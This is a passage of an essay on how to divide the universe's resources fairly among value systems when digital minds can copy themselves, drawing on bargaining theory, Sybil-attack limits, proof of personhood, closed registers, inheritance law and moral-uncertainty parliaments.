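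Chae and Heidhues take the opposite approach and treat each group as one bargainer. In *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues write this solution as a weighted Nash product in which each person's gain has the exponent 1/c, where c is the size of that person's group. The exponents within each group add to 1, so groups dividing a pie get equal shares, and two value systems with ninety and ten representatives would each get half.

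A value system now gains nothing by adding representatives within its group. But the solution assumes that groups are treated equally, so it cannot justify that treatment, and a value system that passes for two groups gets two thirds. Bergantiños and colleagues say that the paradox matters less where members cannot leave their group, as when countries negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions on behalf of their local governments. Value systems have no fixed borders, so choosing the groups is a separate problem.

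In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) derive a family of solutions that includes both extremes. A group's bargaining power is proportional to c^α, where c is its number of members and α is a nonnegative constant. Groups have equal power when α is 0 and power proportional to their membership when α is 1. The next table shows the share that a value system with ninety representatives receives against a rival group of ten.

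| α | Ninety representatives in one group | The same ninety as separate bargainers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 98.9 percent |
| 1/2 | 75 percent | 96.6 percent |
| 1 | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 2 | 98.8 percent | 47.4 percent |

Only α = 0 ensures that a group gains nothing by adding representatives, and only α = 1 ensures that it doesn't matter how a given set of representatives divides into groups, so no value of α does both. Chae and Moulin's conditions leave α open, so someone still has to decide how much the number of representatives should count.

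Fixed weights avoid this conflict. If Maya's value system has a weight of 0.6 and enters under two names, the names must share that weight. With 0.3 each, the product contains x^0.3 × x^0.3, which is still x^0.6. The weight is then an additive entitlement base like those in claims problems, and the parties split a pie of size 1 in proportion to their weights. But Nash's other conditions allow any weights, and Kalai's result gives no independent way to choose them. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, are the same ones that three representatives against two would produce.

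Fixed bargaining weights prevent extra representatives from changing how the gain from agreement is split, but a value system can still use them to improve its fallback, which is what it gets if talks fail. Suppose two value systems have equal weights, and failure to agree would start a conflict that destroys half the resource and divides the rest in proportion to their numbers of representatives. With ten representatives each, both have a fallback of 0.25, and they agree on equal shares. If one side grows to ninety, the fallbacks become 0.45 and 0.05. Agreement still saves half the resource, which they split equally, so the larger side gets 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7. To make the extra representatives worthless, the parties would also need a fallback that does not depend on how many representatives each side has.

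## Is a copy a false name or a new claimant?

A rule that makes extra names worthless is unfair to no one if the names are fake. But a copy of a digital mind may have experiences, plans and an interest in its own future, and refusing it a share might then be as unfair as refusing one to a newborn child. If every copy gets a full share, though, most of the resource goes to whoever copies fastest.

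### From equal status to equal shares

Shulman and Bostrom derive this conflict from three premises. First, digital minds would multiply quickly. People would keep building hardware for them as long as the minds' work paid for it, until wages barely covered the cost of running another mind. Humans might be unable to live on such wages, so they would need support just as an enormous new population asked for it too.

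Two minds that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips, or one grew up from a baby and the other began as a duplicate file.

Third, equal status seems to call for equal treatment. Under widely accepted principles, welfare payments must not discriminate, citizens have equal votes and people are free to reproduce. If all three principles applied to minds that can copy themselves, those that made the most copies would collect nearly all of any basic income and win every election. They could then change the property laws, so a division of the galaxies that rested on ordinary legislation would not last.

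The choice is therefore between changing the rule of one person, one vote and regulating the mass production of minds. Human population growth could eventually exhaust a basic income too, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that digital minds would make limits on reproduction necessary in the short run.

They accept the premise about equal status but deny that it requires identical treatment. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients might choose the younger, who will benefit for longer, without thinking the older one matters less. Similarly, they would allow the law to give copies from illegal mass replication less political power than similar minds with another origin, to remove the incentive for making such copies. This rule would burden minds that did not choose how they came to exist, though few of them would ever exist if it worked.

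It is also unclear whether an exact copy is a new person. Shulman and Bostrom note that it might be a second instance of the same person, in which case sharing one vote would seem natural. But Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. A person with two instances might therefore have twice the claim to welfare but only one claim to a vote. Limiting them to one vote becomes less plausible as the two instances live separate lives and begin to disagree.

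In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could be a person with the same standing as a human citizen even if it were not conscious. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They think no current system qualifies, and that the claims of one that did could be very different from a human's. They also doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons a system contains if it can split into duplicates and merge again. If the law counted every duplicate, a mind could divide into a thousand voters before an election and merge the next day.

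### Objections from the forums

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individual and collective claims. They define a super-beneficiary as a being far better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being. Their first reason for expecting such beings is that digital minds could soon outnumber us. But a million minds that each need as much as a human does would get no more well-being from a star than a million humans would. Digital minds could therefore be numerous without being efficient, either individually or as a group.

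The critic allows that this may only be a misplaced paragraph, but it matters here because the two claims support different conclusions. An efficient mind has a reason to receive a particular resource even if it has no copies. A numerous group has a large claim only if every member counts separately, which is the point in dispute. The objection does not affect the argument about votes and basic incomes, which depends only on numbers.

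The same post denies that equal status requires equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against those who are not disabled. A state could likewise pay humans more than digital minds if humans cost more to keep alive.

Paying according to need would help for a while. Suppose a fund of 1,000,000 supports 1,000 humans, who need 500 each, and a growing number of digital minds, who need 1 each. Equal payments fall below what a human needs once there are more than 1,000 digital minds, whereas payments according to need cover everybody until there are 500,000. Growing from 1,000 to 500,000 takes about nine doublings, which a software population might complete quickly. Shulman and Bostrom also consider spending the money wherever it does the most good. Nearly all of it would then go to digital minds, since the money that supports a human for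 a day might run a digital mind for a year. The forum critic replies that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence for such low costs.

### Welfare without a larger say

A mind's claim to welfare covers what it needs to live well, such as energy, computing time and protection from abuse. A claim to steer is a claim to decide what happens to resources far away. Dividing the universe mostly concerns claims to steer, so perhaps a copy could have full welfare rights without adding to its value system's share of the galaxies.

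Whether fixed entitlements work depends on where the representatives' upkeep comes from. Suppose two value systems have fixed, equal entitlements to a stock of 100 units, each has ten representatives, and each representative needs 0.1 units to live well. If upkeep comes out of the common stock, it takes 2 units and leaves each system 49 to allocate. If one system grows to ninety representatives, upkeep takes 10 units and leaves each system 45. The growing system still has no more to allocate than its rival, but its growth has reduced the rival's share by 4 units.

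Some value systems would also profit from an open-ended promise of welfare, which would in effect give them a larger say. If the growing system aims to fill the universe with happy minds like its representatives, then their upkeep serves that aim. It now has 9 units for upkeep and 45 to steer, so 54 units go to its purpose instead of 50.

Charging each system for the minds it creates removes the gain. The rival then keeps 49 units to steer, however many copies the other system makes, while the growing system still has 50 in total, with 41 to steer and 9 for upkeep. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other measures, requiring prospective parents to post a bond that covers their offspring's needs, which would collect the same charge in advance. The charge fails if a maker creates copies without paying. The copies are blameless and still need support, so a ruthless value system could leave more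 compassionate rivals to provide it.

Some rights serve both claims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people protective rights, including rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Property rights are an awkward case because a copy that can save for its own security can also save to buy a galaxy. But that copy would be buying an existing entitlement from a willing seller, whereas giving every new mind a share creates a new entitlement by shrinking everyone else's.

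Votes are harder to confine. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She lives under laws and economic rules but cannot vote, own property or sign contracts. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because a rational agent has a strong interest in having a say in what affects her. Occasional attention to her well-being would not make up for the lack of a say.

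Emma's interest supports giving her a vote on the rules she lives under more than it supports giving her a share of galaxies she will never visit. A constitution could let her copies vote on local law but prevent any majority from changing how distant resources are divided. This separation would need protection, because whoever controls enough of the distant resources may eventually have power over Emma too.

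### What an identity check can establish

All these arrangements require someone to know which minds exist. Online systems usually have the more modest aim of ensuring that each human has only one account. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes several versions of this method, which is called proof of personhood. The private company World scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. Porcelli's own scheme relies on the digital identity wallets that European Union states must offer their residents. An issuer checks a person's identity and gives them anonymous tokens, which show a website that some person vouches for a visitor without revealing who that person is.

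Each version depends on a trusted issuer, and having several issuers weakens the limit. *Personhood credentials* (2024) sets a standard of one credential per person per issuer, so someone who enrols with five issuers can hold five credentials.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur argued that participants cannot, in practice, do without an issuer by checking one another. The paper considers computers that know each other only through messages. Two of them can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something together that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one computer needs for a single puzzle. Douceur proves four limits on tests of this kind.

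The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so a cheat with ninety times that participant's resources can pass under ninety names. The tests must also run at the same time, or one computer can pass any number of them in turn.

Participants might instead accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. If three vouchers are enough, three conspirators can admit as many false names as they like, and so can one cheat who has already passed under three names. Vouching can also fail when honest members run their tests at different times. If there are ninety such members, a cheat with a single weak computer can introduce itself under a different name to each of thirty groups of three. Each name then has three honest vouchers, so everyone accepts all thirty.

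Without a central authority, the checks are reliable only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone runs the tests at the same time, and more participants must vouch for a newcomer than there are cheats. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system. They would be even less realistic for a civilisation spread over several galaxies, where a message to the nearest large galaxy takes about two and a half million years. Any reliable count would probably have to happen before the colonists leave.

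Even if a system successfully checks that each account has a different person behind it, one party may still control many accounts. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied Idena, a digital currency that began in 2019 with the aim of giving each person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all users had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. Bots failed the puzzles, and very few people could manage more than one account. To discourage sales of accounts, the system locked up a fifth of each user's earnings, and someone who sold an account could withdraw that money at the buyer's expense.

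Organisers found that they could pay people to keep taking the tests and hand over control of their accounts. The reward for half an hour's work was between 2 and 14 dollars, enough to make this worthwhile. By May 2022, 23 parties controlled at least about 40 percent of the accounts and the distribution of almost half the rewards. Nearly all those accounts had a real person behind them who had been recruited as a delegate, so an identity check gives no grounds for rejecting them.

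Genuine copies would also pass a simultaneous test, since each is a distinct mind. The test might not count digital minds correctly either. Shulman and Bostrom think such minds could run thousands of times faster than ours. At a thousand times human speed, two minutes would give one mind more than 33 hours of thinking time, enough to take the test for hundreds of people.

A check for a human eye or a birth certificate would keep the copies out. But it would exclude a digital mind that nobody had copied, and it would admit any number of human children raised to support a cause. Anyone who relies on this check is assuming that digital minds don't deserve shares, and still can't tell which of them are duplicates.

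### Limiting reproduction

The most direct remedy is to restrict copying, either with bonds or with a quota of permits. A bond ensures that the new mind has enough to live on, but if the mind also gets a vote, posting a bond buys a vote, which favours the rich. A quota avoids that problem unless people can sell their permits. However, a quota must eventually give new minds less freedom to reproduce than their makers had, because if every new mind received permits to make two more, each generation could be twice as large as the one before.

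If humans with the same abilities would accept such limits, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, the limits need not reflect prejudice against machines. But people who think that creating good lives is valuable in itself would still see each refused permit as a loss.

Secret copying is the obvious way around the limits. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would have to control what happens on any computer capable of housing a mind, including private ones. To protect privacy, they suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime it finds and forgets everything else. They add that encryption may make some things easier to hide. Recognising hidden copies once they come forward rewards whoever made them, but the copies are the ones punished if recognition is refused.

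### Closing the register

A register closed on a set date is still a head count like those already described. It makes later copying pointless but gives people a reason to multiply before the deadline. The United States used such a register in 1971 to settle the land claims of Alaska Natives. The statute, published by GovInfo, extinguished the claims and required a roll of all Natives born on or before 18 December 1971 and alive on that day. Those on the roll became shareholders in new corporations that received land. According to Alaska Public Media (2021), the corporation in Utqiaġvik, in the far north, gave each of its shareholders from the roll 100 shares.

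People born later soon had reason to complain. In the *Juneau Empire*, Brown described a 28-year-old man who received 6,000 dollars in dividends in one year, while his 25-year-old sister received nothing. The sister, who said people like her were called "the afterborns," also could not attend the corporations' meetings or vote for their boards.

Congress later let the regional corporations ask their shareholders whether to admit descendants. One of them, Sealaska, began with 15,782 shareholders (Sealaska 2021). They voted in 2007 to open enrolment to people born after the deadline, and about 6,300 descendants have since joined. If every newcomer received as many shares as an original member, each original member's portion would drop by about 29 percent. Many shareholders elsewhere have been less willing to accept such a loss. Sealaska's *Life Estate Enrollment* reports that half of the other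 regional corporations have not authorised shares for descendants.

Reopening a register of value systems to new members would restart the contest that the register was meant to end. A value system with a majority on the register could vote to admit its own copies and keep everyone else's out. Sealaska limits the effect of new members by giving them shares that end when they die and that they can't give away or bequeath, but digital minds that never die would hold such shares permanently.

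### Dividing one portion among copies

A third remedy admits later minds but gives each copy part of its original's vote and portion, so the lineage's total stays the same. This makes the portion a divisible entitlement, the only kind that leaves nothing to gain from splitting or merging.

Someone still has to decide how a lineage divides its share among its members. Suppose Olga has one vote and makes a copy, so each has half a vote. If she makes a second copy and splits only her own half with it, she and the second copy have a quarter each and the first copy keeps its half. The copies then have unequal votes only because of the order in which Olga made them. If all three take a third instead, the first copy loses a third of what it had because of a decision it took no part in.

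Inheritance law has a precedent in *per stirpes* division, or division by branch. Suppose a woman's two children die before her, one leaving a single child and the other leaving four. Division by branch gives half the estate to the only child and an eighth to each of the other four grandchildren. Division by head would give each grandchild a fifth. Under division by branch, a family gains nothing by producing more heirs, but grandchildren equally related to the woman receive very different amounts.

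The founders of the company that makes Gore-Tex set up a trust that divided about 7,000 shares among their grandchildren according to the size of each family. Global Legal Post's *Adoption scheme* explains that Susan Gore's three children were to receive 95 shares each, while each of her siblings had four children, who were to receive 420 each. Her branch would therefore get 285 shares and each of the others 1,680. Equal division by branch would have given each family about 1,400.

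In 2003 Gore secretly adopted her former husband, Jan Otto, who was 65, so that her parents would have another grandchild on her side. She revealed the adoption after her mother's death, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery. Ballotpedia's *Delaware Supreme Court rules heiress cannot adopt ex-husband to increase inheritance claim* reports that by then Otto had decided to keep the money for himself, after first saying he was acting for the children's benefit. The state's Supreme Court refused to let the adoption increase the family's share.

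Otto was a real man with a valid adoption, so he would have passed an identity check. His case also shows the risk of adding self-interested representatives, who may keep what they collect. A copy that sincerely shared Gore's aims would have been more reliable, and a court would have found it harder to establish why she had made it.

Splitting a vote among copies would be unfair to them mainly because a mind's share would depend on its ancestry. After ten rounds of doubling, each member of a lineage would have 1/1,024 of a vote, while a human child would grow up to have a whole vote without reducing its parents' votes. Identical twins also get one vote each, although, unlike copies, they can't be produced in large numbers just before an election.

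The rule also needs a way to identify a mind's parents. A maker could alter a copy slightly and present it as a new individual, or train a mind from scratch to have the same aims. Taking the new mind's portion from whoever caused it to exist would address some of these cases. But a mind may have a developer, a hardware owner and a customer who ordered it, and each has a reason to say the portion should come from one of the others.

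### Keeping markets and elections

Liberal institutions may be able to handle copies without any special scheme for dividing the universe. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, defend markets and democracy for the far future, including for a civilisation spread over much of the reachable universe. They see no fundamental difficulty in markets with many AI participants, because markets already cope with one trader who directs millions of transactions a day through software. AI systems that pursue goals of their own would need legal rights and duties.

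They oppose dividing space equally among all persons, because very small holdings make deals expensive and let a few owners block large projects. They would rather create clear, medium-sized property rights, even if the first arrivals take them, and let trade move resources to whoever can use them best. They point out that Standard Oil's enormous early lead did not let it dominate today's markets.

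Giving property rights to first arrivals would make head counts irrelevant, but value systems would then race to arrive first. Trade would also do less to correct the result than it did for oil, because a value system that always wants more stars has little use for money except to buy other stars. It would usually keep whatever it had seized.

Goldstein and Salib accept that cheap copying could break democracy. AI voters might outnumber humans, and whoever bought the most computers could create the most supporters. Human reproduction is less dangerous because children are expensive and parents have little control over the details of their political opinions. These differences in cost and control are a better reason to treat copies differently from children than what each is made of, and the same reasoning would apply to humans if they became as cheap to produce and as easy to program.

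One remedy they suggest is denying votes to AI systems that simply carry out a particular human's wishes, since those votes would duplicate that human's. For AI systems with preferences of their own, they suggest capping the combined vote, and they would put most such rules in a constitution so that a temporary majority could not repeal them. A cap protects humans as a group, but it does not protect one AI value system from another. If AI voters are capped at 30 percent of the vote and two value systems have ten voters each, each system has 15 percent. If one grows to ninety voters, its share rises to 27 percent and the other's falls to 3 percent.

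They also suggest requiring random variation in the political outlook of new minds. If a new voter's opinions were drawn at random from those of the existing electorate, its maker could not expect to gain from creating it. But the maker could create a thousand such minds and delete those whose opinions it disliked. Preventing this would require protecting every new mind from deletion and from later changes to its opinions. A digital mind would also lose the freedom to make a copy that shared its convictions, whereas human parents may try to pass theirs on.

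## Would giving shares to value systems instead of representatives work?

Quotas, closed registers and shared votes all depend on counting minds, so each requires a ruling on which copies to count. A divider could instead group representatives by what they want done with the resource, putting two in the same group if and only if they want the same things. Each group would get a share that doesn't depend on how many representatives the group has. In the simplest version, each of m groups gets 1/m of the whole.

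Under this rule, a value system with ninety representatives and one with ten each get half. Adding representatives to either side would not change the split. Nobody has to decide whether a copy is a new person, because a copy that shares its original's aims joins a group that already has its share. The group's members could hold that share in common. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest, on a smaller scale, that closely related instances of an AI system might have collective rights in their intellectual property.

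### How large would the shares be?

Several authors have described a universe divided by values, but none proposes equal shares. Forethought describes a split in which common-sense values get the Milky Way, one galaxy in 4 billion, and total utilitarians get the rest. Forethought thinks the two sides could reach this deal by trade even if one of them were a small minority. This is a forecast about trade, not a rule for setting shares, and Forethought adds that any such bargain depends heavily on how much power each side starts with.

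*Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, divides the universe into shells around the Earth. The inner shells, with about 1 percent of the universe, go to mundane values, which a human-sized quantity of resources can satisfy. The rest goes to exotic values, for which more resources are always better.

Bostrom and Shulman's split, which gives humans 0.01 percent, is between kinds of beings, so humans with rival aims would still have to divide the human share. Out of 4 billion galaxies, the smaller side would get one in Forethought's version, 400,000 in Bostrom and Shulman's, and 40 million in *Stratified Utopia*.

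The figures can differ this much because the smaller side needs so little. *Stratified Utopia* defends its split by arguing that each side gets about 99 percent of what it could have hoped for. Its author is still troubled by calling a division fair when one side has almost all the stars, but suspects that stars measure value no better than gold or land do.

The essay gives this outcome only about a 5 percent chance. One condition for it is that mundane and exotic values have comparable weight when the allocation happens. The essay considers five ways the allocation could come about: a market, a war, a negotiation, a single AI system that carries out what humanity would want after reflection, or an autocrat who holds both kinds of values. Weight means wealth in a market and military strength in a war, and a value system could increase both by adding representatives who work or fight. If one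 value system comes to dominate, it takes everything. So dividing the universe by values does not automatically stop a value system from gaining a larger share by multiplying its representatives.

These proposals also leave open how to divide the outer 99 percent among rival value systems that all want more of it. A rule such as equal shares per group would have to solve that problem.

### Allies are not rivals

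The best argument for grouping representatives by value system is that it avoids the impossibility proof for fair cake-cutting. The proof requires two rivals with identical valuations. Hana and Ivo aren't rivals if they both want the galaxies filled with temples to the same god. Hana values a galaxy Ivo owns as much as one she owns, so she has no reason to envy him, however they divide their holdings. The rule can therefore give them one share between them without treating either unfairly.

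Hana also gets at least a proportional share. If there are n representatives in m groups, she counts her whole group's share, 1/m, as a gain, and 1/m is at least 1/n. If every group values all the stars equally, no group prefers another's share to its own, and no stars are wasted. For agent-neutral claimants in correctly drawn groups, the division is therefore proportional, envy-free and efficient, and extra names gain them nothing. If twenty representatives support four causes and each representative wants every star, the halving rule would hand out about 0.004 percent of the stars, while grouping would hand out all of them, a quarter to each cause.

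Giving shares to value systems requires information that the cake-cutting rules don't use, since those rules are based only on how much each claimant values each part of the cake. A temple-builder and a hedonist, who wants as much pleasure as possible, are rivals, but they might both value every star equally and submit identical reports. Hana and Ivo, who are allies, would submit that same report. To tell the two cases apart, the divider has to know what each claimant would do with the stars. If a party can state a false aim and collect a second group's share, the impossibility proof applies again, with value systems in place of names.

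Grouping doesn't help with self-regarding claimants, even when their tastes match. Suppose Hana and Ivo are now collectors who each want to own galaxies, and their only rival is one temple-builder. If the divider groups the two collectors, they get half the stars, or a quarter each. Hana can then open a second account and collect two thirds of the group's half, leaving Ivo with a sixth of all the stars. The temple-builder loses nothing, but the proof still applies within the group. If the divider instead treats each collector as a separate value system, all three parties get a third. Hana's second account then raises her share to a half, partly by reducing the temple-builder's.

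Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a larger case of the same kind, in which a million people each own a galaxy. Each person would most like to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves and places almost no value on anyone else's simulations. This makes them rivals, even though they could all describe their wishes in the same words.

Each of these people also wants more of something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations, but values a galaxy of it only a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations. If they all gave up their simulations, a million galaxies would go to the shared good, and each person would value that a thousand times as much as the simulations they gave up.

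Giving each value system an equal share would work badly in this case. The divider would find a million separate self-regarding aims and one shared aim, so the only thing everybody values would get about a millionth of the universe.

### Splitting a value system into variants

Giving shares to value systems stops them from gaining by adding followers, but a value system can still gain by presenting itself as several. If there are four value systems, each gets a quarter. If one of them presents itself as five, there are eight groups, so its total rises to 5/8 and each of the others drops to 1/8. It needs only five existing members to do this, each professing a slightly different creed. If the other three respond in the same way, there are twenty groups and each of the original four is back to a quarter.

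The divider might require each group to use its share as it said it would, so that a false creed would cost something. Imagine that a group wanting round temples registers a second creed that calls for square ones, and that it values a square temple at a fraction q of a round one. It started with a share of 1/m. It now has two shares of 1/(m + 1), which together are worth

(1 + q)/(m + 1).

This is more than 1/m whenever q is greater than 1/m. Against three rivals, the group gains from adding a second creed as long as it values a square temple more than a quarter as much as a round one. If there were originally a hundred groups, the threshold would be a hundredth. The requirement therefore deters only variants the group itself would find nearly worthless, and it deters fewer of them as the number of value systems grows.

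People would also hold many variants sincerely. Forethought argues that two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, could still want very different futures because they could disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Ten such questions with two possible answers each would allow 1,024 distinct value systems.

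Time for reflection might increase the number of value systems further. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. If people reflected for long enough, with help from advanced AI, there could eventually be as many value systems as people. Giving each value system an equal share would then mean giving each person an equal share.

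Broader groups would bring rivals together instead, because people with very similar values can still be each other's closest competitors. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods. If a divider gave them a single share as a religious group, they could not agree how to use it. Each of them would probably find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

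Equal shares also reward disagreement. If two of four groups settle their differences and merge, their combined share falls from a half to a third. A movement's leaders would have a reason to keep a doctrinal quarrel going after most members had stopped caring about it.

### Ten followers against a billion

Under this rule, a sect of ten gets as much as a faith of a billion, so each member of the sect has 100 million times as much influence as each member of the faith. This objection is connected to the last one, since the faith could avoid the disadvantage by splitting into 100 million sects of ten.

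The inequality matters less if the faith is easy to satisfy. *Stratified Utopia* mentions religious people who care about particular places, such as Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges, and would accept no substitute. Forethought recommends setting aside a small fraction of resources for views that a small fraction can satisfy, because this could give people who hold them a nearly ideal future while taking very little from everybody else. But if both the sect and the faith want as many stars as possible, the faith's members seem to have little reason to accept that their number is irrelevant.

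A minimum size for groups does not solve the problem. If a group needs ten members to qualify, ninety representatives can form nine groups while their ten rivals form one. The larger side then gets 90 percent, the same share it would get from a head count.

Weighting each group by its number of followers gives the same 90 percent openly. Inventing variants no longer helps, because nine groups of ten carry the same weight as one group of ninety, but making copies helps as much as before. Chae and Moulin's bargaining solutions involve the same choice between weighting groups equally and weighting them by followers. A compromise between the two still leaves something to gain from both variants and copies.

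Shares could be based on follower counts from a fixed date in the past. If value system A had 60 followers on that date, B had 30 and C had 10, they would get 60%, 30% and 10% of the stars. Like a dated head count of people, this is an additive base, so A gains nothing by copying its followers and B gains nothing by splitting into sects.

Shares given to value systems would stop matching their support when people change their minds. Suppose 25 of B's 30 followers convert to C. B's five remaining followers would still control 30 percent of the stars, while the 35 people who now support C would control only 10 percent. A value system's followers would also have a reason to pay people to profess its creed just for the initial count.

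If the weight belongs to the followers instead, converts take it with them. C then rises to 35 percent and B falls to 5, and hiring believers is useless unless a contract binds them to stay. But this is a head count of people on a fixed date. The value systems receive nothing in their own right and are only pools into which people put their own units. People with units would also become targets for persuasion, so a value system that could not gain votes by copying its followers might still gain them by copying its missionaries.

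The choice of date also affects the result. Forethought observes that very few people today have values that extend to distant galaxies, so an early count would give most of the weight to people who have barely considered the question. But an early date might make agreement easier. Forethought suggests that in a bargain held now, some people could get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they are very rich, they mainly want more of everything, which is harder to satisfy. Bostrom and Shulman think the dead may also have a claim, and that past generations might deserve more than 1 percent of humanity's allocation. Counting dead believers would presumably favour old religions over recent ideas.

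### The same problem inside one mind

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty debate a smaller version of this problem. Someone unsure which moral theory is correct must decide how much influence to give each one. The simplest approach, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory they find most likely.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that what My Favourite Theory recommends depends on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie has 60 percent credence, or degree of belief, in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a view that forbids killing one person to save ten. My Favourite Theory recommends the killing. Sophie then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each 30 percent. The other view now has her highest credence, so My Favourite Theory recommends that she refuse to kill, even though both versions of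 utilitarianism still favour killing and her total credence in them is still 60 percent.

Splitting hurts a theory here because it divides the theory's support, whereas under equal shares per group each fragment gets a full share. Either way, the outcome depends on where someone draws the line between theories.

In 2014 Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed that two theories are versions of the same one only if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. If someone dividing the universe adopted this test, two groups would count as one value system only if they would never want to use any resource differently. The test would combine variants that differ only in name, but even the smallest real difference would create another claimant.

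MacAskill and his co-authors think that such a fine test makes My Favourite Theory absurd. They imagine Tracy, who has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 98 percent in prioritarianism, which gives extra importance to benefits for people who are worse off. Tracy is not sure how much extra, so she has 1 percent credence in each of 98 versions. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when it conflicts with all 98 versions of prioritarianism. Giving each theory an equal share would be absurd in the opposite way, since the prioritarian versions would get 98 of the 99 shares.

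Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that if the 98 versions clearly belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, which My Favourite Theory could use. Gustafsson also suggests that a theory with an arbitrary element, such as an exact degree of priority, may deserve its disadvantage. The first reply carries over to dividing resources, because a divider who can recognise trivial variants can also combine them. The second carries over less well. Arbitrary details may make a creed less likely to be true, but it is unclear why they should weaken its followers' claim to resources. Gustafsson still rejects My Favourite Theory, because it can require a plan that is worse than some alternative according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

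### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea that Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to one's credence in it. If a person has 90 percent credence in utilitarianism and 10 percent in egoism, a parliament of 100 seats has ninety utilitarians and ten egoists. If utilitarianism turns out to have ten equally plausible versions, each gets nine seats, and the total is still ninety. Under My Favourite Theory, the decision would instead follow egoism, because its 10 percent credence exceeds the 9 percent in each version of utilitarianism.

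Newberry and Ord make this point about versions that agree on the choice at hand. The versions would disagree about how to use the stars, so the voting rule matters for that choice. If the plan with the most votes wins, the egoists' ten votes beat the nine votes for each utilitarian plan, unless the utilitarians unite behind one of them. Newberry and Ord favour a rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Under that rule, the utilitarian plans together have a 90 percent chance of winning, however many there are.

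For a value system that always wants more, a 10 percent chance of everything is worth as much as a certain tenth, so a divider could hand out shares instead of chances. In the parliament, delegates bargain before they vote. Even a large majority has a reason to offer concessions, because every vote for an option it dislikes gives that option some chance of winning.

Newberry and Ord would let the delegates believe the lottery will decide, then pick the option with the most votes, to avoid occasionally choosing a plan that almost nobody supports. This works with imaginary delegates, but real value systems would notice. A majority certain of winning would have no need to bargain, so a real division would have to use the promised proportional shares.

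### What could take the place of credence?

Credence protects the parliament because one person holds all of it and it always totals 100 percent. If that person discovers a new version of a theory, they can only divide the credence they already had. But rival value systems don't share a single mind whose credence could set their weights.

Bostrom and Shulman list several reasons for a compromise among values, and these reasons support different ways of weighting value systems. One reason is to hedge against moral error, which suggests weighting each value system by the probability that it is right. If the parties could agree on an impartial arbiter, the arbiter might supply those probabilities. But a faith with a billion followers might then get almost nothing because the arbiter found its doctrines implausible. The arbiter would also have to count a thousand copies' agreement as one piece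 of evidence, since the copies would all have inherited the same mistakes.

Another reason is to reflect the variety of people's moral views, which suggests counting people as of a date that copying can no longer affect. Bostrom and Shulman also mention realpolitik, which suggests weighting value systems by their power, but the systems could increase their power by making more copies.

Perhaps the closest equivalent to credence is a register of people, taken on a set date, that gives each person one unit to divide among the value systems they support. As *Stratified Utopia* points out, most people hold both mundane and exotic values. Someone might put 0.3 of a unit on a comfortable life near Earth and 0.7 on distant temples. If the temple-builders later split into two sects, that person has to split the 0.7 between them. New copies have no units, so they add nothing. The fixed total alone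 provides this protection, so the divider never has to decide which sects count as the same value system.

The register does not solve the problem of the million galaxy owners. Each would still put their whole unit on their own simulations and hope that the others funded the good they all share. Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that prevent this. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, which would remove their reason to contribute. Forethought thinks such goods are most likely to be funded if power is widely spread and a government can tax everyone to pay for the goods they vote for. If votes followed the units on the register, nobody could swing such a vote by making copies, but a majority could still tax a minority for aims the minority did not share.

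## How could one tell which representatives share a value system?

A divider who wants to give each value system one share must first group the representatives by value system. For this purpose, two representatives share a value system if neither minds which of them holds a resource. A devoted mother may not mind whether she or her son owns a galaxy, but if her son minds, the two do not share a value system.

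### Four kinds of evidence

Common origin is the easiest test for digital minds, because copies of one file start out identical. But copies that have lived apart may come to disagree, and Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will be able to reprogram the goals of digital minds directly. Two minds from the same file could have opposing values, and a divider who went by origin would wrongly count them as sharing a value system. A value system can also evade the test by recruiting unrelated minds or training new ones.

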